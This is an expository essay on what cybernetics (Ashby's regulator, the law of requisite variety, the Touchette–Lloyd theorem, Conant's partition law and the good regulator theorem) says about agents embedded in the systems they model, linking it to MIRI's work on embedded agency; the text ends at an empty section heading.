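# What cybernetics learned about agents that model systems they belong to

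## Regulators, observers and the problem of being inside the system

Cybernetics is usually defined as the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, when engineers, neurologists, anthropologists and economists found they were building much the same models under different names. For example, an automatic pilot and a reflex of the cerebellum both correct a movement that has started to go wrong. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field, from the Greek word for a steersman, in his 1948 book *Cybernetics: Or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*.

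A steersman is aboard the ship he steers, so its rolling disturbs his hand, and if it sinks, he goes down with it. In most of their mathematics, cyberneticians treated the controller as if it were outside the system. Some of them noticed this omission early and asked what changes when a controller or observer is part of the system it controls or observes. Artificial intelligence researchers have since taken up a closely related question under the name of embedded agency.

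### The people and the books

As Scott recounts in *Second-order Cybernetics* (2004), the Josiah Macy Foundation held a series of conferences in the 1940s and 1950s on circular causation and feedback in biological and social systems. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and Heinz von Foerster, a young physicist from Vienna, edited the proceedings, partly to improve his English. The conferences began before the field had a name, and the organisers adopted the title of Wiener's *Cybernetics* after it was published.

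W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), a British psychiatrist who directed research at a mental hospital in Gloucester, did much to give cybernetics exact definitions and theorems. In 1948 he built the homeostat, a machine that searched for a new equilibrium whenever something disturbed it. *Design for a Brain* (1952) sets out the theory behind the machine, and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) builds the general theory from little more than school algebra.

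Von Foerster, by then a professor at the University of Illinois, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory there in 1958 and directed it until he retired in 1976. Ashby moved to the university in 1960. The laboratory's other guests included the logician Lars Löfgren, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and the British cyberneticians Gordon Pask and Stafford Beer. Scott worked for Pask and is partisan (he calls the laboratory "an island of sanity"), but the dates and the guest list do not depend on his sympathies.

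### Systems, states and feedback

Ashby's theory is about how things behave, whatever they are made of. For him, a state is any well-defined condition that an observer could recognise if it occurred again. A machine is determinate if, when its surroundings stay constant, its present state fixes its next one.

A system, in Ashby's sense, is a list of variables that somebody has to choose from the endless supply any real object offers. A pendulum has an angle and an angular velocity, but also a temperature, a chemical composition and a coating of bacteria. Suppose an experimenter pulls a 40 cm pendulum 30° to one side, releases it, and records only its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10°, and then 24° on the other side. If the experimenter then releases the same pendulum from rest at 10°, a quarter of a second later it is at 3°, still on the side where it started. The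 state "10°" has led to two different successors, which a determinate machine does not allow. The experimenter has left out angular velocity. When it is listed beside the angle, every state has a single successor again.

Feedback exists between two parts of a system when each affects the other. If x′ and y′ are the next values of x and y, the pair x′ = 2xy and y′ = x − y² has feedback. If the first rule were x′ = 2x, x would still affect y, but y would no longer affect x. Ashby gave the term "feedback" less weight than its later fame suggests. Four parts that all affect one another contain twenty loops, and knowing the properties of all twenty would still not give complete information about the whole system.

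### Variety, entropy and mutual information

A regulator has to cope with whatever might happen, so Ashby needed a way to measure sets of possibilities. The variety of a set is the number of distinguishable elements in it, or the logarithm of that number to base 2, measured in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. Variety depends partly on the observer, because some observers can distinguish elements that others cannot. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 configurations, but a distant viewer who cannot tell one arm from the other sees only 36.

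Entropy, the measure that Claude Shannon introduced in his theory of communication, takes account of how probable each possibility is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Ashby's example is a set of British traffic lights that shows red about 42 per cent of the time, red with yellow 8 per cent, green 42 per cent and yellow 8 per cent. Its entropy is 1.63 bits. Entropy is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithmic variety, which is 2 bits for four combinations. Ashby warned readers against carelessly relating this entropy to the entropy of statistical mechanics.

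Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, for someone who knows Y. Suppose a driver can make out only whether the red lamp is on. That knowledge cuts the uncertainty about the lights from 1.63 bits to 0.63, so the mutual information between the lamp and the full signal is 1 bit. Ashby does not use the term, though he works with the joint and conditional entropies from which it follows. The measure captures statistical dependence and nothing more. Two variables can share many bits without either one representing the other in any richer sense.

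### The regulator and its diagram

A regulator is the part of a system that keeps some outcome within bounds despite disturbances, which are events that would push the outcome out of bounds if the regulator did nothing. For an organism, these outcomes are its essential variables, such as body temperature or blood volume, which must stay within limits for it to survive. Ashby explains survival as staying within a set of states. In his example, a mouse running from a cat is still in the set "living mouse" if it turns its head or loses an ear, but not if it is in four pieces.

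His basic diagram has four letters:

```
    D ─────────► T ─────► E
    │            ▲
    └────► R ────┘
```

D is the disturbance, R the regulator, T the environment and E the outcome. T is short for "table", because one can write the environment as a table that lists the outcome of every pairing of disturbance and response. The arrows are channels of communication. A disturbance reaches both R and T, R responds, and the disturbance and response together determine E.

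Consider a water bath that a thermostat has to hold between 36 and 37 °C. D includes cold flasks, draughts and patches of sunlight. T is the water, the tank and the heater, E is the temperature, and R is the switch that turns the heater on and off. This case needs one change to the diagram. The thermostat has no means of detecting that someone is approaching with a cold flask. It receives information only when the water begins to cool, so the arrow into R has to start from E:

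```
    D ─────► T ─────► E
             ▲        │
             └── R ◄──┘
```

Ashby calls this an error-controlled regulator, since some error must occur before it can act.

Ashby suggests comparing two thermostatically controlled water baths by running both for a day against similar disturbances and looking at their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives no clue to what happened during the day. In Shannon's terms, the mutual information between the disturbances (D) and the outcome (E) is close to zero, because the regulator (R) has kept the variety in D from reaching E. A tortoise's shell does this passively, while a fencer without armour has to watch his opponent and parry, so a great deal of information must flow into R so that almost none reaches E.

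### The regulator inside its world

In both diagrams R stands apart from T. This is a good approximation for a thermostat, because the switch hardly warms the water and the water hardly affects the switch. It is a worse one for brains, firms and computers. The brain that helps to keep body temperature steady is part of that body and works badly in a fever. A firm that sets its prices by forecasting the market is part of that market, and a computer that manages the cooling of a data centre also heats it. In such cases the regulator causes some of the disturbances and is affected by others, so a full description of T would have to include R.

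Ashby saw part of this. He counted as T the environment together with whatever parts of the organism the regulation has to take for granted, so the line between R and T need not follow the skin, and he let the observer decide where to draw such lines. His theorems are about variables, which a theorist can separate on paper even where one mechanism carries them all, so the difficulty does not refute the diagram. But the diagram has no arrow by which the environment could change how R works, as opposed to what R receives, and none by which R could take itself as its object. The goal also comes from outside, since Ashby assumes throughout that other considerations have fixed requirements, such as a cat's need to keep dry or a fish's need to keep wet, before the theory of regulation begins.

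In 1974 von Foerster distinguished first-order cybernetics, the study of observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, the study of observing systems. An engineer who models a thermostat is doing first-order work, while someone who explains how that engineer, with a limited brain and particular purposes, came to divide the world into R and T is doing second-order work. Scott argues that the distinction was implicit in cybernetics from the beginning, and Ashby's semaphore example supports him, since the semaphore's variety already depends on the viewer. The second-order programme grew to include Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis, or self-producing systems. But by Scott's own account, much of the programme's effort went into epistemology, education and social theory, which leaves open how much of it a designer of regulators could use.

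### Dualistic and embedded agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, has posed a more technical version of the question. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his mind the whole game and every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is a fact about that world, and she is smaller than the world and made of the same kinds of parts.

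Alexei is a dualistic agent, which means he is modeled as being outside his environment and connected to it only through inputs and outputs. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she models and acts on.

The standard formal ideal of a dualistic agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised and which Demski and Garrabrant use as a foil. At step k, AIXI takes the action

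$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for a universal computer U and stands for one hypothesis about the environment. The last sum covers every program that, given the agent's actions a, would output exactly the observations o and rewards r in question. Each program gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one and simple environments dominate. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step to the last, m. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from step m. The sums weigh the observations and rewards the environment might send, and the maxima select the best action at each step, until only the present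 choice is left.

Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every environment that a program could generate. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no program on its list is an exact copy of it, and none of its hypotheses describes a world with AIXI in it. *Embedded World-Models*, a companion piece from MIRI, objects that AIXI defines rationality only by making the agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. This is a separate problem from the fact that nobody could ever run AIXI. Emmy cannot meet that size condition even roughly, because her environment includes her, and no agent can hold a full copy of itself in its head.

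Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of embedded agents. They lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about themselves and improve themselves, and their parts resemble the parts of the environment. Ashby's regulator falls between Alexei and Emmy on this list. The arrows in his diagram are well-defined channels, like Alexei's. But R can be far smaller than T, and unlike AIXI, it can be an ordinary machine coupled to another ordinary machine. The diagram doesn't include any reasoning by R about itself.

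The four marks lead Demski and Garrabrant to four problem areas:

- Decision theory: how an agent can choose the best action when its choice is itself a fact about the world, so that it has no ready-made function from actions to outcomes to maximise.
- Embedded world-models: how an agent can form good models of a world that is much larger than the agent and contains it.
- Robust delegation: how an agent can build a more intelligent successor, or turn into one, without losing its original goals along the way.
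- Subsystem alignment: how an agent can remain a single agent, with no parts inside it that pursue goals of their own.

Demski and Garrabrant stress that the areas overlap. For example, an agent can improve itself only because it is made of parts that can be changed, which also means those parts can work against it. A result from cybernetics bears on embedded agency if it makes at least one of these problems easier to solve, or even easier to state. Stating them would already be progress. On the first problem, Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that they could not yet say, even in theory, what optimisation by an embedded agent is.

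## How much variety a regulator must have

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what any regulator can achieve, however well built. Ashby proves it for a regulator that is separate from its environment, using little more than counting.

### The table game

Ashby asks his readers to forget about regulation for a while and watch a game. Two players, D and R, sit before a table that has a row for each of D's moves and a column for each of R's. D chooses a row. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Here each player has three moves:

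| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get a by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It can get b or c just as reliably, so anyone who can give R orders has complete control of the outcome, whatever D does.

Most tables are less favourable to R. In the next one D has six moves and R still has three:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
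| 1 | a | d | e |
| 2 | c | a | f |
| 3 | d | c | a |
| 4 | b | f | c |
| 5 | e | b | d |
| 6 | f | e | b |

No column contains the same outcome twice, so if R never changed its move, every change in D's move would change the outcome. Ashby's proof rests on this condition. Suppose R tries to make every round end in a. Each of the three columns contains only one a, so at most three of D's six moves can lead to it. The other rows must lead to at least one other outcome. One is enough, because R can always get a by playing α, β and γ against rows 1 to 3, and always get b by playing α, β and γ against rows 4 to 6.

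The same count works for a table of any size. With c columns and no repeats, a single outcome can cover at most c rows, so r rows need at least r/c outcomes. In logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of D minus the variety of R:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

In the six-row table, D has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of variety and R has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which leaves 1 bit. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety".

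The law gives a minimum that R may not be able to reach. If all eighteen cells had held different outcomes, R would have been left with six outcomes whatever it did. Ashby mentions a press photographer who needs a camera with at least twenty settings to photograph twenty subjects that differ in brightness and distance. A camera with twenty settings of the wrong kind would satisfy the inequality but still take bad pictures.

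### The same law in bits

Counting treats all of D's moves as equally important. Ashby's second proof uses entropies, so it also covers disturbances that are common or rare. The joint entropy of D and R can be added up in either order:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

The rule against repeats now becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). In other words, once R's move is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Substituting this gives

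H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) = H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E),

and therefore

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The term H(R|D) is easy to overlook. Suppose R ignores D and picks columns by throwing a die. R's moves have plenty of variety, but knowing D tells nobody anything about them, so H(R|D) equals H(R). The two terms cancel, and H(E) is at least H(D). Random variety in the regulator removes nothing. The useful quantity is H(R) − H(R|D), which is the mutual information between disturbance and response, so the law can be written more simply:

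H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

Ashby concludes in his commentary, though not in his slogan, that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. He matches this with Shannon's theorem that the amount of noise a correction channel can remove from a message is limited by the amount of information the channel carries. The disturbance corresponds to the noise, the regulator to the correction channel, and constancy to the message, which therefore has an entropy of zero.

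One of Ashby's exercises uses the law of requisite variety to estimate the disturbances a ship faces, based on how much control its bridge has. The bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten it presumably amount to no more than that.

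### Environments that do some of the work

Few real environments satisfy the rule against repeats. A large tank of water barely changes temperature when someone dips a cold flask into it, so many disturbances lead to the same outcome even without the thermostat. Ashby allows for this by letting each outcome occur up to k times in a column. One outcome can then cover kc rows, and the minimum falls to r/(kc). With twelve disturbances, three moves and k = 2, R might reduce the outcomes to two.

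In the entropy version, he weakens the condition to H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K, where K is the number of bits the environment absorbs unaided. The same steps as before then give

H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − I(D;R).

Because the formula includes K, the law doesn't require a regulator to be as complicated as the world around it, though people sometimes read it that way. A tortoise can manage with a very small brain because its shell has a large K. An embedded agent can likewise be much smaller than its world and still do well if most of the world's variety never reaches anything the agent needs to keep steady. But someone has to find out what K is, because a critic who is free to choose it after watching the regulator can reconcile the law with any performance.

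### A law that no experiment can break

Ashby insists that the law "owes nothing to experiment". He compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. The law concerns the possible arrangements of letters in a rectangle, so no new device, circuit or element could overturn it. Experiments are needed earlier, to find out what the table is.

Ashby is right that the theorem owes nothing to experiment, but its applications are only as reliable as the tables behind them. In his boldest application, he writes that people commonly called Hitler's control over Germany total, but that as regulation it amounted to one man-power and no more. He adds that the future must test whether this is true. Since the theorem itself needs no such test, the open question is presumably whether Germany fits its assumptions.

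Another of his exercises gives a rough idea of how large one man-power is. A general receives reports through ten signallers, each sending 60 two-bit letters a minute for eight hours, and can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day and can send 360,000. If the rule against repeats held for a whole country, a ruler with these channels could cancel at most 360,000 bits of disturbance a day, and any beyond that would affect the outcome.

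The rule does not hold for a country. Habit, law and fear make many disturbances end the same way without any decision by the ruler, so K is large. Its size also depends on what the ruler counts as an outcome. If he only cares whether his government survives the year, the outcome has at most one bit of variety, and 360,000 bits a day may be more than he needs. The same 360,000 bits would be far too few to determine what every household says at dinner.

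Ashby's figure also depends on who belongs to R. If R includes the party, the police and the civil service, it has the variety of all those people. If R is one man, they belong to the environment, where their work counts towards K. The figure is safe only if R is one man, and then it is close to a truism, since one man can contribute no more than one man's worth of selection. The figure also does not measure harm. An order to invade or not to invade is a single bit, and it can decide whether millions of people live. Ashby's claim should therefore be limited to detailed control, where it is very likely right.

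### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Ashby assumes K, but the physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd showed how to derive it from the behaviour of the environment alone. They first stated their theorem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) gives a second proof, which shows more clearly when a regulator can reach the limit.

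Let X be the state of the environment before the regulator acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. A blind regulator chooses A without any information about X, so that I(X;A) = 0. Control engineers call this open-loop control, and a hand brake is an example. A sighted regulator, or closed-loop controller, lets A depend on X. Let B be the largest reduction in entropy that a blind regulator could achieve from any starting distribution of X. Then, for every regulator,

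H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

The proof starts with only the occasions on which the regulator takes one particular action a. On those occasions X has some distribution, and the environment behaves exactly as it would under a blind regulator that always took a. The entropy can therefore fall by at most B, so H(Y|a) ≥ H(X|a) − B. Averaging over the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B. Knowing the action can't increase uncertainty about Y on average, so H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X;A).

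The averaged inequality in the middle of this proof is Ashby's condition, with X as his disturbance D, Y as his outcome and B as his K. Ashby had to assume that the condition held for the regulator in question. Touchette and Lloyd prove that it holds for every regulator, with a value of B that depends only on what each action does to the environment. It is fair to treat X as D because Ashby says that D may include the environment's initial state.

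B has to cover every starting distribution, including those that seem irrelevant to the case at hand. Consider sixteen equally likely states in two groups of eight. One action sends every state in the first group to a single state of that group and leaves the second group alone. The other action does the same to the second group. A blind regulator can reduce the initial 4 bits to 2.5. A regulator that knows which group the state is in can always collapse that group, leaving 1 bit. One bit of information therefore improves the result by 1.5 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a blind regulator could remove 3 bits if all the probability started in one group. B is therefore 3, and the most that a regulator with one bit of information can remove is limited to 4 bits.

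### A five-bit guessing game

A guessing game shows how loose the limit can be. A computer picks a five-bit string at random, and a player enters a five-bit guess. If the guess matches, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. The player wants to minimize the entropy of the printed string.

A player who sees nothing should enter any fixed string except 00000, such as 11111. Then 00000 comes up with probability 2/32, because it results both when the original string is 00000 and when the original string matches the guess. 11111 never comes up, and each of the other thirty strings has probability 1/32. The entropy is 4.938 bits, slightly less than the original 5. A player who sees the first bits of the string can copy them and fill in the rest of the guess with 1s.

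| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy (bits) | Reduction (bits) | Theorem's limit on the reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.938 | 0.063 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.851 | 0.149 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.637 | 0.363 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.108 | 0.892 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.829 | 2.171 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

B is 1 bit in this game, because a fixed guess can merge at most two strings into one, which removes at most 1 bit of entropy. The first bit the player sees removes less than a tenth of a bit of entropy, while the fifth removes 2.8 bits. The theorem limits only the total reduction, so the last bit seen can remove far more than one bit of entropy.

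Information is necessary for any reduction beyond B, but it does not guarantee one. A player could see all five bits and enter the opposite string, such as 10011 for 01100. This guess carries all 5 bits of information about the computer's string but never matches it, and the output keeps its full 5 bits of entropy, a worse result than that of the player who saw nothing. If the computer ignored the guesses, no strategy would help.

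A more realistic regulator can waste information by reacting too strongly. Touchette and Lloyd consider one that reads an error through a noisy sensor and subtracts the whole reading. If the noise has the same variance as the error, the reading carries half a bit of information about the error, but subtracting it just replaces the error with sensor noise of the same size. Subtracting half the reading reduces the error's entropy by the full half bit. The right fraction is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the error and N that of the noise, so to make full use of its sensor, the regulator has to subtract less of the reading when the sensor is noisier.

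Under the theorem, a regulator can also be optimal without reaching the right state. In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the environment is a single bit, and the regulator can flip it or leave it alone. A regulator with a perfect sensor flips every 1, so the bit always ends at 0. If the sensor is always wrong, the regulator flips every 0 instead, and the bit always ends at 1. Both regulators remove all the entropy, so both count as optimal. Ashby had noted that a good thermostat must keep the temperature within a narrow range and that the range must be the right one, but entropy measures only how narrow the range is.

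Some environments make B negative, so a regulator needs information just to stop things getting worse. Touchette and Lloyd apply their theorem to the logistic map, a simple equation whose successive values vary chaotically. At the setting they use, a small deviation from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.78 at each step, so holding the system at the equilibrium takes at least log₂ 1.78, or about 0.83, bits of new information per step.

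### One capacity, several uses

So far we have treated R as having a capacity for information but no internal structure. A real regulator is made of parts, and some of its activity goes into coordinating them. Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, worked on this after writing *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) with Ashby. In 1976 he published a set of laws of information for systems with many variables.

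The central one is the partition law. Levis (1983), in *Information Processing and Decisionmaking Organizations*, writes it out for a system with an input, an output and any number of internal variables. Add up the entropies of all the internal variables and the output, and call the sum the system's total activity. It divides exactly into four parts:

total activity = throughput + blockage + coordination + noise.

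- Throughput is the mutual information between input and output.
- Blockage is the information about the input that the internal variables hold and the output lacks.
- Coordination is the amount by which the separate entropies add up to more than their joint entropy, because the parts constrain one another.
- Noise is the entropy that remains in the system for someone who knows the input. Levis points out that it can be useful, for example when a decision maker chooses between two procedures at random.

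The proof only divides total activity into parts. By definition, total activity is coordination plus the joint entropy of all the variables. The input accounts for some of that joint entropy, and the rest is noise. The part the input accounts for consists of throughput, which reaches the output, and blockage, which stays inside.

Suppose a regulator receives two random bits, only one of which matters. It stores both in memory and acts on the relevant one. The memory has 2 bits of entropy and the output has 1, so the total activity is 3 bits. One bit is throughput, one is blockage, and one is coordination, since the output has to agree with part of the memory. If the regulator stores another irrelevant bit, the total rises to 4 while the throughput stays at 1. Input that its sensors never register adds nothing to the total.

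The partition law is an identity, so it constrains a decision maker only when combined with a ceiling on total activity. Levis supposes that a person can process at most F bits a second, so if inputs arrive every τ seconds, throughput, blockage, coordination and noise together cannot exceed Fτ bits per input. More of one leaves less capacity for the others. Boettcher and Levis (1981), in *Modeling the Interacting Decision Maker with Bounded Rationality*, use such a ceiling to represent bounded rationality, the idea that people's limited ability to process information keeps them from considering every option. In their model, a decision maker with no ceiling can settle on one fixed way of choosing procedures, while one with a ceiling may do better by mixing several. But mixing adds to coordination, because the decision maker must set up a procedure's variables each time it is used again.

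Levis also shows that extra equipment can use up a decision maker's limited processing capacity. Suppose a decision maker looks up constants in a database instead of keeping them in each procedure. The constants have zero entropy, and throughput, blockage and noise stay the same, but coordination rises. The argument depends on a single limit for all four kinds of activity, which Levis assumes but does not measure. A regulator with separate hardware for sensing and acting could easily have separate limits.

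### When the disturbance reaches the regulator

A fever disturbs the brain that is helping to control it. Ashby's entropy inequality still holds in such a case, because he derives it "whatever the causal or other relations" between the disturbances (D), the regulator (R) and the outcomes (E), but the sizes of its terms change.

Suppose again that the disturbance is a single bit, now with equal chances of being 0 or 1. The regulator has a perfect sensor, but heat makes its circuit take the wrong action one time in ten. D and R each have 1 bit of entropy, and H(R|D), which would be zero in a reliable regulator, is 0.47 bits. By Ashby's inequality, at least 0.47 bits must reach the outcome, and here exactly that amount does. A better sensor would not help, because the errors occur in the circuit after the sensor has read the bit correctly.

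Ashby's way of dealing with noise in the environment is to redraw the boundaries so that the noise belongs to D. One can treat the heat in the same way. D then has two parts, and the regulator could respond to both if it had information about its own faults. But that information would have to come from some further component, which the heat might also affect. Engineers usually settle for duplication. Suppose three copies of the circuit each err independently one time in ten, and a reliable device takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. Here are Conant's quantities for the two designs, in rounded bits:

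| | One circuit | Three circuits and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Total activity | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Throughput | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Blockage | 0 | 0.05 |
| Coordination | 0 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Entropy left in the outcome | 0.47 | 0.18 |

The regulator quadruples its activity to gain 0.29 bits of throughput. It could not use this design under a ceiling of 3 bits. The gain also depends on the faults being independent, but a fever or a hot machine room is likely to affect all three circuits at once.

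A regulator inside its environment can also cause disturbances. Ashby concluded that only more variety in R can lower the minimum, but this applies when the variety of D is "given and fixed". In the data centre, a larger computer would give off more heat. If each bit added to its capacity added more than one bit to the disturbances it had to handle, enlarging it would raise the minimum. The law doesn't rule this out. To find the best size, an engineer would need to know how D depends on R, which Ashby's table doesn't include.

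Taking events in order removes part of the difficulty. Touchette and Lloyd extend their theorem to continuing control by conditioning each step on the controller's earlier actions. The heat from one action is then part of the state that the next action must handle, and the limit holds at every step. Badreddin (2002), in *Information theoretic unified modelling of autonomous systems*, goes further and treats a mobile robot and its surroundings as one information-processing system. The system's processing power is the sum of five parts: input filtering, internal connections, internal noise, disturbance of the output and net transmission. Even in this combined model, someone still has to decide which variables should stay steady.

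There is a stricter limit if the whole system is closed. The original proof in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* starts from the conservation of entropy. If X is the regulated part and M is everything else, including the regulator, then

H(X) − H(X′) = H(M′) − H(M) + I(X;M) − I(X′;M′),

where the primes mark the values after control. Any entropy that X loses must either appear in M or use up information that M already had about X. In the one-bit example with a perfect sensor, the regulator copies the bit into its memory and then sets the bit to 0. The environment has lost 1 bit of entropy, but the memory still holds a random bit that no longer matches anything outside. Before the regulator can use that memory again, it has to move the random bit somewhere else.

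## Whether a good regulator must be a model

The law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve with a given amount of information, but it doesn't specify how the regulator must use it. In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Until then, engineers had treated model-building as one option among several. If Conant and Ashby were right, someone designing a traffic controller for an airport could begin with a model of the airport without the "nagging fear" that the work would be useless, and neurophysiologists would know before any experiment that the brain models its surroundings.

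The theorem in the paper is correct but much weaker than the title suggests, mostly because of what "good", "simple" and "model" mean in the proof.

### From pheasants to entropy

One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter firing at a pheasant. The disturbances D include the angle of the bird's flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. S is the state of everything else that matters, such as the bird and the gun, and R is what happens in the hunter's brain. S and R determine an outcome Z (the E of Ashby's earlier diagram) through a function ψ, which serves the same purpose as his table. The good outcomes, in which the shot hits the bird, form a set G.

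The obvious definition of a good regulator is one that keeps the outcome in G whatever the disturbance. Conant and Ashby write this as

ρ ⊂ [ψ⁻¹(G)]φ,

where φ gives the state of S that each disturbance causes and ρ gives the regulator's response to it. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on the paper's notation when he tried to reconstruct the theorem on his blog in 2016. A reply to him, *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), explains the formula through Ashby's table game. ψ⁻¹(G) is the part of the table whose cells contain good outcomes. Each disturbance leads to some row, and the regulator's move has to be one that has a good outcome in that row.

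Conant and Ashby do not use this definition, or the set G, in their proof. They mention two other measures of success, the average size of the error and the entropy H(Z) of the outcome, and choose entropy because it applies even to outcomes that people can only classify, such as the species in a trawler's catch. In the theorem, regulation succeeds when H(Z) is as low as possible.

### The lemma and the mapping

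The theorem is about a single round of regulation. S takes each of its values with a fixed probability. The regulator responds with an action R, which it may choose partly at random, so the conditional probabilities p(R|S) describe it completely. A regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(R|S) gives a lower H(Z). According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulators, those with no needless randomness, always respond to a given state with the same action, so each can be described by a mapping h from S to R. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

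The proof uses a basic property of entropy. Take two outcomes with probabilities p and q, where p is at least as large as q, and move a small amount of probability Δ from the less likely outcome to the more likely one. The other terms of H(Z) stay the same, and the entropy changes at the rate

log₂ [(q − Δ)/(p + Δ)].

The fraction is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls.

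Suppose that in some state s, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome a and sometimes one that leads to outcome c. Across all states, one of these outcomes is at least as likely as the other. If the regulator produced that outcome slightly more often in state s, and the other less often, H(Z) would fall, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. Therefore, in any one state, all the actions that an optimal regulator ever takes must lead to the same outcome.

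This is the lemma, which Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, estimates is 90 per cent of the substance. The remaining step removes any randomness. If an optimal regulator chooses randomly between two actions in state s, both lead to the same outcome, so it can drop one of them without affecting H(Z). Doing this in every state leaves one action per state, which is the mapping h.

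Much of the conclusion follows from the definition of simplicity, since a regulator with no randomness left once S is known is one whose action is a function of S. The lemma adds that removing the randomness never raises the entropy. This result has a modest practical use. As Conant and Ashby point out, a designer looking for the best regulator need only search the mappings from S to R. With three states and three actions, there are 27 such mappings but infinitely many sets of probabilities.

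### Five regulators for one table

The following table is adapted from Harwood's example. The three states are equally likely, and the cells give the outcomes.

| | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a | c | b |
| s₂ | b | a | a |
| s₃ | c | c | a |

Only a appears in every row, so a regulator can bring H(Z) down to zero only by always producing a. Here are five regulators, with their entropies and mutual information in bits:

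| Regulator | In s₁ | In s₂ | In s₃ | H(Z) | Is R a function of S? | I(R;S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | r₁ or r₂, by coin toss | r₂ | r₃ | 0.65 | No | 1.13 |
| Exact | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | 0 | Yes | 1.58 |
| Merging | r₁ | r₃ | r₃ | 0 | Yes | 0.92 |
| Coin-tossing | r₁ | r₂ or r₃, by coin toss | r₃ | 0 | No | 1.13 |
| Scattering | r₂ | r₁ | r₃ | 1.58 | Yes | 1.58 |

The wavering regulator produces a with probability 5/6 and c with probability 1/6. Since a is already the likelier outcome, the lemma implies that choosing r₁ more often in s₁ will lower H(Z). Choosing r₁ three times in four lowers H(Z) to 0.41 bits, and always choosing it lowers H(Z) to zero. Always choosing r₂ in s₁ would instead raise H(Z) to 0.92 bits.

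The exact and merging regulators are both optimal and deterministic, so both are models in the theorem's sense. Anyone who knows the exact regulator's action can work out the state. The merging regulator takes the same action in s₂ and s₃, so knowing its action is not enough to tell those two states apart. In their abstract, Conant and Ashby wrote that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which normally implies a one-to-one correspondence, but the merging regulator shows that their theorem does not establish one.

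The coin-tossing regulator is just as successful, but its action is not a function of S, so it does not count as a model. Yet its action carries more information about the state than the merging regulator's. Conant and Ashby would call it unnecessarily complex. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, doubts that this is the right sense of complexity, since a noiseless regulator could be harder to design than a noisy one. He also points out that the proof shows only that if there is a good regulator, some good regulator is a function of S.

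The scattering regulator is as faithful a model as the exact one, because each state has its own action. But it produces all three outcomes equally often, which is the worst possible result. So a regulator can be a perfect model in Conant and Ashby's sense without regulating anything.

### An action that never changes

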